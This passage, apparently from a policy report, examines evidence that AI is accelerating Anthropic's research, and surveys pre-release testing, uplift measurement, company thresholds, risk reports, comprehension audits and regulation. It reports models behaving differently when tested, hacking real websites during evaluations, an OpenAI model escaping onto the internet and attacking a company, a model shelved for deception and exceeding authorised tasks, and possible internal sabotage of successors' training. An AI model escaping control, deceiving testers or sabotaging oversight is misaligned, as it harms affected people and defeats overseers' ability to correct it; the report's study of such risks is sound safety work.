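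The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. Adding the newer internal models makes this explanation less plausible and raises the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

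METR had separately tested one of those internal models, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the assessment calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In its pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on strong results in a contest to train a small language model faster, and on information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

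### A single jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported in April that the model's gains were above the previous trend. The company attributed them to specific factors other than AI-accelerated research, but said it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

With only one model above the old trend line, an estimate of the new slope depends heavily on when the forecaster thinks the faster pace began. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the model's scores, Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress in two months, which put it about six months ahead of the old trend. The new pace was about four times the old one if it began two months before the model, twice the old one if it began six months before, and one and a half times if it began a year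 before. Later models were needed to narrow the estimate.

A single jump in scores can also look at first like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and one of them gains an extra 7.5 points because the company made it unusually large. Scores then rise at twice the usual rate over the six months that include the jump, 1.5 times over a year, and 1.25 times over two years, although the underlying pace never changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility for Mythos Preview, which reportedly belonged to a new and larger class of models.

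Based on the newer models, METR concluded that there had been more than a jump. It was also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But the data fit a combination of a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it began ten weeks later to allow time for the model to affect research. The commenter suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently, but warns that the scores are so noisy that the whole pattern could be chance.

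After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. The best ECI scores across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and the industry did not speed up twice. Perhaps Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

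This could help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 with all developers included. If the other developers had already sped up before October 2025, the earlier trend would be steeper and the later change smaller. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what happened next. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026, which means the earlier causes must have weakened while AI's contribution grew. A second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers also rely heavily on agents, would support METR's account. If OpenAI's scores continued along the same line, nostalgebraist's explanation would be more plausible.

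### How much of the change came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic removed from the published quotation.

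The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the 1-point increase, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without it. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI would account for 0.32 of the 0.4-point increase.

AI was mostly helping people do research, not replacing them. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic's researchers nonetheless described "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have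 little basis for judging that finding because Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks METR considered.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the increase in output. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

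The estimate starts from "effective compute", a measure of capability that combines better algorithms with more training compute:

E = M × T

T is training compute, and M is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. Suppose M and T each triple every year, so that their product, E, grows ninefold. At twice that pace, E would grow 81-fold in a year. If T still triples, M has to grow 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one. Research on algorithms must therefore go three times as fast to double the overall pace. If training compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

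Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas formula:

research speed = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives the four- to ninefold increase.

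Cotra then adjusts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to grow faster just to maintain the new pace. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months of faster progress the necessary increase in labour is about tenfold. A tenfold increase means that each researcher can do ten days' work in a day, including the thinking, reading and talking. Giving every researcher nine colleagues would usually add less, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

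Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close. But the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave the polls little weight.

The tenfold figure is much less certain than the doubling it starts from, because each step magnifies any error in the one before. The table assumes that algorithms and training compute contributed equally to progress, and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra assumes a weight of one half for labour.

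| Overall pace with AI's contribution alone | Speed of research on algorithms | Labour needed, weight of two-thirds | Weight of one-half | Weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (80% of a rise to 1.4) | 1.64 | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 1.8 (80% of a rise to 2) | 2.6 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times | 18 times |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 times | 9 times | 27 times |

METR's lower figure for the pace would reduce the estimated increase in labour from nine times to less than three. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also increase its compute for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its earlier trend implied, tripling the speed of research would take 4.5 times as much labour rather than nine.

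The formula also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, but one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggested that it can't. If that estimate were right, no increase in labour could have doubled the pace, and AI could not have caused most of the acceleration by making researchers more productive.

### Checkable tasks, a stock market listing and missing evidence

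METR's main estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Companies train their models heavily on such tasks, so scores could rise quickly even if progress on less clearly defined work did not speed up. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated and that some of the gain could come from overfitting, in which a model improves more on particular tests than in general ability.

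Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal work at OpenAI and Google supports this concern, but Anthropic has not published data detailed enough for the same comparison. A gain limited to checkable tasks would still help with much of AI research, but it would give little reason to expect models to get better at choosing which research to do.

Some observers also see a commercial motive for Anthropic to report impressive figures. When METR's assessment appeared, the company was preparing for what Chan and Huamani reported could be the largest public share sale ever. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* noted that Anthropic's own productivity figures, published earlier in the year, were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. METR's analysis partly addresses this objection because METR is a non-profit that took no payment and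 reached its own conclusions, though it relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

Anthropic also had reasons to understate the acceleration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a doubling caused by AI would meet a threshold in the company's safety policy. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how fast progress was accelerating, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. The share sale alone therefore doesn't show which way the figures might be biased.

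The missing evidence is a more serious problem. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and pointed out that OpenAI had published more. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the investigation. He suggested that the US Congress demand the full version, which would allow a second check without giving the details to competitors.

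### Automation sooner, and an explosion after it

Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than readers had expected, and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that until it produces superintelligence.

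The first needs little argument. If AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised, and is improving faster, full automation is closer. The second depends on whether the feedback loop meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues set out. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also needs compute for experiments.
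3. More research effort produces more capable models.

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to think, because a moderate rise in ECI seems to have produced a large increase in labour. He also thinks the second stage is a little stronger. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra compute, and a doubling that came mostly from labour would refute them. It would not rule out a later shortage of compute, which Davidson always found more plausible. Companies may also need ever larger training runs to benefit from new algorithms.

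The evidence on the third stage depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI greatly increased the labour, the extra effort roughly explains the extra progress, and the third stage need not be much stronger than people thought. If AI contributed little, the same effort must have produced more progress than expected. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of at least one stage. This is a good reply to someone who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI caused it. The argument is weaker if nostalgebraist is right, because the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning could make research more productive only temporarily.

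Davidson is still unsure whether an explosion will happen. Even without one, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and does not think society could cope with that.

### Who had expected less

Many well-informed people had expected a smaller effect. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. On Cotra's assumptions about labour and compute, with equal contributions from algorithms and training compute, Greenblatt's range corresponds to multiplying labour by 1.7 to 2.6. Doubling the pace of progress corresponds to multiplying labour by nine, so the error looks much larger when measured in labour than in the pace of progress.

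Estimates from the spring were also modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. After the announcement, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's staff as productive as if they all worked four times as fast. That assessment could have been right in April and out of date by October, since Anthropic had newer models by then.

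Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published. Outsiders had reason to discount such statements from a company with shares to sell, but that meant discounting the people who could see the unreleased models.

How far off the forecasters were depends on the true acceleration, which is still uncertain. If it was closer to 1.3 times, Greenblatt's forecast was about right and METR's earlier doubts were reasonable. If it was 2 times or more, some of the people who study AI research most closely underestimated a change that was already under way.

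## Tests before release and thresholds set in advance

A company that can't predict when a dangerous ability will arrive can still test its models often enough to catch it early. It then has to forecast months ahead instead of years, because it only needs confidence that its models will stay below the dangerous level until the next test. It also has to decide in advance which result would count as a warning and how it would respond.

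### How a test can rule out a danger

Evaluators seldom test for the harm itself, since nobody should let a model help build a real weapon to find out whether it can. They use a proxy task instead, usually one that is easier than causing the real harm. A model that cannot break into a simulated network with no human defenders will almost certainly fail against a defended one, so failure on the proxy is good evidence of safety. Success is harder to interpret. When OpenAI's Astra models broke into the AI Security Institute's undefended network, evaluators could no longer point to failure on that test as evidence of safety, but the result did not prove that the models could break into a real company's network.

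The company also needs a safety margin, because models keep improving between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The proxy task has to be easy enough that a model that narrowly fails it would still be safe after that much improvement.

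Tests scheduled by growth in compute, rather than by the calendar, become more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. If the pace doubles, it grows ninefold in six months, so a company that tests every half-year needs a much larger margin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, schedules a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or significantly riskier. Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot yet give much detail on which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

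Proxy tasks stop being useful once models pass them. By August 2026 this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Evaluators can write harder tasks, but these are closer to the real danger, so less margin is left when a model passes them.

### What better use of the same model can add

The margin also has to cover the elicitation gap, since users may find ways to get more out of a model than its testers did. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known early estimate. It reviewed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to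 more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Those that needed fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

A company that tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute would therefore need a margin of about 20-fold (4 × 5) to allow for one typical technique, and 80-fold (4 × 20) for one of the best. These figures are rough because each technique helps with some tasks much more than others. Companies have also since built many of the 2023 techniques into their models, so testers now start closer to a model's full ability.

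Large gaps remain on particular tasks. On the planning task that Cheng and colleagues used, a tester who allowed the original Qwen model only one attempt per problem would have missed most of the correct answers a user could get through repeated attempts, although that user would also need a way to recognise the right answer.

Outside testers have little time to close such gaps. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, while someone who wants to misuse a released model can spend months on it. METR could read the model's reasoning and ran a few tests of its own, such as a contest to train a small language model faster and an open-ended research task. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Models that suspect they are being tested may also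 behave differently, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Predicting harmful uplift from public benchmarks

For misuse, a model's score matters less than how much it helps a person do harm. Researchers call this help uplift, and they measure it with experiments on people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people who also have the model. They define the uplift ratio as

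U = HAI/H

where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. If 5% of novices complete a task unaided and 15% complete it with a model, U is 3. If nobody can do it unaided and some can with the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

The ratio U is unstable when few people succeed without AI. If one of 50 people succeeds without AI and five of 50 succeed with it, U is 5. If one more person had succeeded without AI, U would be 2.5. A study would need roughly 220 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for this level of statistical power because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm, and they criticise existing studies for being too small.

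Such experiments can take months, and companies now release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose a regression that predicts uplift from a model's public benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are the scores. Researchers would estimate the weights β from earlier models whose uplift they had measured. For a new model, a company would calculate the predicted uplift and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a level set in advance.

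This would be much cheaper than running a new trial for every model, but it is an untested proposal. The weights would come from the small studies that Vaccaro and colleagues criticise. With ten benchmarks and uplift measurements for only ten models, researchers could find a formula that fit the old results perfectly but was useless for the next model. The method is also least reliable when a model gains a kind of skill that no earlier model had, and that is when a safety team most needs a warning.

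Proxy tasks need checking too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers first show that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar harmless tasks, for instance by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in the results. A correlation just above 0.5 would meet that standard, so a task could pass and still be a weak guide to the real harm.

### When internal use comes first

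A test before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while the company is using it internally. The danger from AI research ability arises largely inside the company, because models help to train their successors there. According to Anthropic's policy, the near-term risk of sabotage by misaligned AI applies mostly to systems used extensively within AI companies. Such systems might be able to influence how their successors are trained and alter the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

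Some models never reach a public release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public models and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Anyone relying on the general index would have had little warning of the gain in research ability, which mattered most inside the company.

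Tests can cause harm before a model is released. Mowshowitz points out that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after OpenAI's own incidents.

One of those incidents, in July, also showed how hard it can be to apply a threshold to real events. An OpenAI model exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI was treating its newest model as "High" for cyber risk, one level below Critical. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe attack, such as one that gave deep control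 over a computer's operating system.

Tests can still stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

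OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the company will accept a commercial cost because of a test result. But the tests that stopped the release measured what the model tended to do, so they provide little evidence about whether companies can detect dangerous capabilities in time. A company can also still use a model internally after cancelling its release.

### Three thresholds for AI research

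Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of AI research ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* compared here is from September 2025. All three companies try to identify both full automation of research and a large acceleration of progress:

| Company | Full automation | Acceleration |
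|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost | Progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical) | An AI agent is better than human research scientists | A generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

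OpenAI also has a lower level, High, at which a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Google DeepMind's wording on acceleration is the easiest to apply early, but it uses the word "substantially", so the company can decide how much acceleration is enough.

A numerical threshold can also take a long time to trigger. The online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's fivefold acceleration must last several months to count. If "several" means seven, the company would make almost three years of progress at the 2024 pace before reaching the threshold. The critique also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety document that no outside evaluator had tested.

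OpenAI can declare the Critical level earlier if it recognises a superhuman research agent, so the delay matters mainly if it fails to recognise one. The critique proposes stopping when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. That would be more objective, but METR already struggles to measure horizons of a few days, and a model could complete long programming tasks and still be poor at choosing what to research.

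The companies' responses differ more than their definitions do. OpenAI's framework bars deployment of a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The development requirement matters for research ability because a rule about deployment alone would not affect a model that OpenAI used only to train other models. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft and wants a documented argument for safety before large-scale internal use as well as before release.

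Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of the policy adopted in February 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers and malicious employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

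Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. Crossing the threshold also requires an outside review if the company has redacted so much of its public risk report that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The policy does not automatically stop training.

Anthropic says it made the change because if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument when competitors are close behind, and it resembles Conitzer's case in which holding back alone gains little. But the change makes the threshold less useful as a substitute for a forecast. The original aim was to settle the response before commercial pressure arrived, and the company will now decide much of it after crossing the threshold.

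### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR reviewed the evidence and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as negative.

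A small survey can easily miss an important minority view. If 20 people answer and none thinks a model can replace a researcher, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think so. METR's earlier research also showed that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, and a larger sample would not correct that error.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because later tests and the absence of any public report of automated research suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. METR's most important criticism turned out to be that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic clarified its threshold in April after readers found the wording unclear, and by August the debate was about acceleration.

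The August report rated the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

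Over a year, a speedup of 1.97 times instead of 2 means 23.6 months of progress at the old pace instead of 24, a difference far too small to measure. In its review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's broader assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

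Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. The interval around METR's benchmark estimate for October included a doubling. A company that had to act unless it could rule out a doubling would act on that evidence, while one that acted only when confident of a doubling would wait. Anthropic's policy combines the two standards, since the company has to "observe or expect" a doubling but only has to find it plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase. OpenAI applied the more cautious standard to Astra's hacking ability in August, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.

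Whether progress crosses a threshold depends as much on the baseline as on the measurement. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest extended progress it has observed without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The wording leaves unclear whether the baseline covers only Anthropic's models or the whole industry's. METR's estimate was much lower when it included other developers' models, so the same evidence could put Anthropic close to its threshold or well below it.

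The delay in publishing may have mattered more than the exact number. METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace, it would have made 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time. METR's lighter review of another part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Outside reviewers working under those terms can find weak arguments in a report, but they are unlikely to find evidence that the company left out.

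Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made sensible release decisions, but he would like them to follow a threshold even when it seems mistaken. Otherwise, a company under pressure to release a model can usually find a reason not to apply it.

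### Whether a red line can be concrete

AI researchers surveyed by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) were sceptical about defining effective thresholds, or red lines, for automated AI research, although 14 of the 25 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. One said that the more concrete a red line was, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses the survey.

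The phrase "substantially faster" in the companies' thresholds, for example, describes the worry well but is hard to enforce. A limit on the time horizon would be easier to enforce, but a company could cross it without any self-sustaining acceleration, or accelerate dangerously without crossing it. The survey had only 25 participants, so it is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but the objection doesn't depend on how many people share it.

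Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit based on what people understand. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of research, such as a change to the way a model is trained, and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together, the staff would need to thoroughly understand its design, how it works in practice and how they made it, and know its results well. They would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than anyone else in the field can.

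If they failed, they would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until they had corrected the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI company that has made human understanding a condition for continuing development.

Tests and thresholds are needed because people can approve an AI's work without understanding it. When Claude is "leading" a task in Anthropic's sense, a person must approve the result but doesn't have to understand the code. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as the amount of code grew.

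Auditing a sample of projects would be good at finding a widespread problem but poor at finding a single dangerous change. If staff did not understand 10% of their projects, 20 random audits would find at least one of those projects 88% of the time. But if auditors examined one project in 20 at random, they would miss any particular project 95% of the time. Choosing the most important projects would improve the odds of finding a dangerous change.

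The researcher's objection applies here too. A team could understand every change it made and still be part of a runaway acceleration, because it can know how a new training method works without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. Audits would bring back people who might notice a problem, and would probably slow research enough to give them more time. Audits also cost more as AI does more of the work, which gives companies a reason to weaken them.

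Another proposal is oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its monitoring detects the sabotage. Lifland and colleagues (2026) propose a cap on the compute used for capabilities research and a compulsory delay before a new model can work on AI research. The delay addresses the problem of internal use before release most directly, because it would give testers time with a model before the model could affect its successor.

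### What the rules require

GovAI notes that company frameworks have shaped the law, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring capability forecasts. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide major risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

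The code also calls for lighter tests at set points during development and a safety margin that allows for abilities the tests may have missed. Companies must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. But each company chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and how they use outside evaluators. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law therefore covers models that the public never sees, but it does not require a forecast or an independent audit.

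The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the European and Californian rules. It sets risk tiers for hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has no separate tiers for AI self-improvement, although that remains a category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A legal duty to forecast when a model will reach the next tier may therefore not produce a forecast of when AI will automate AI research.

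The newest American commitments come from a voluntary accord with the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
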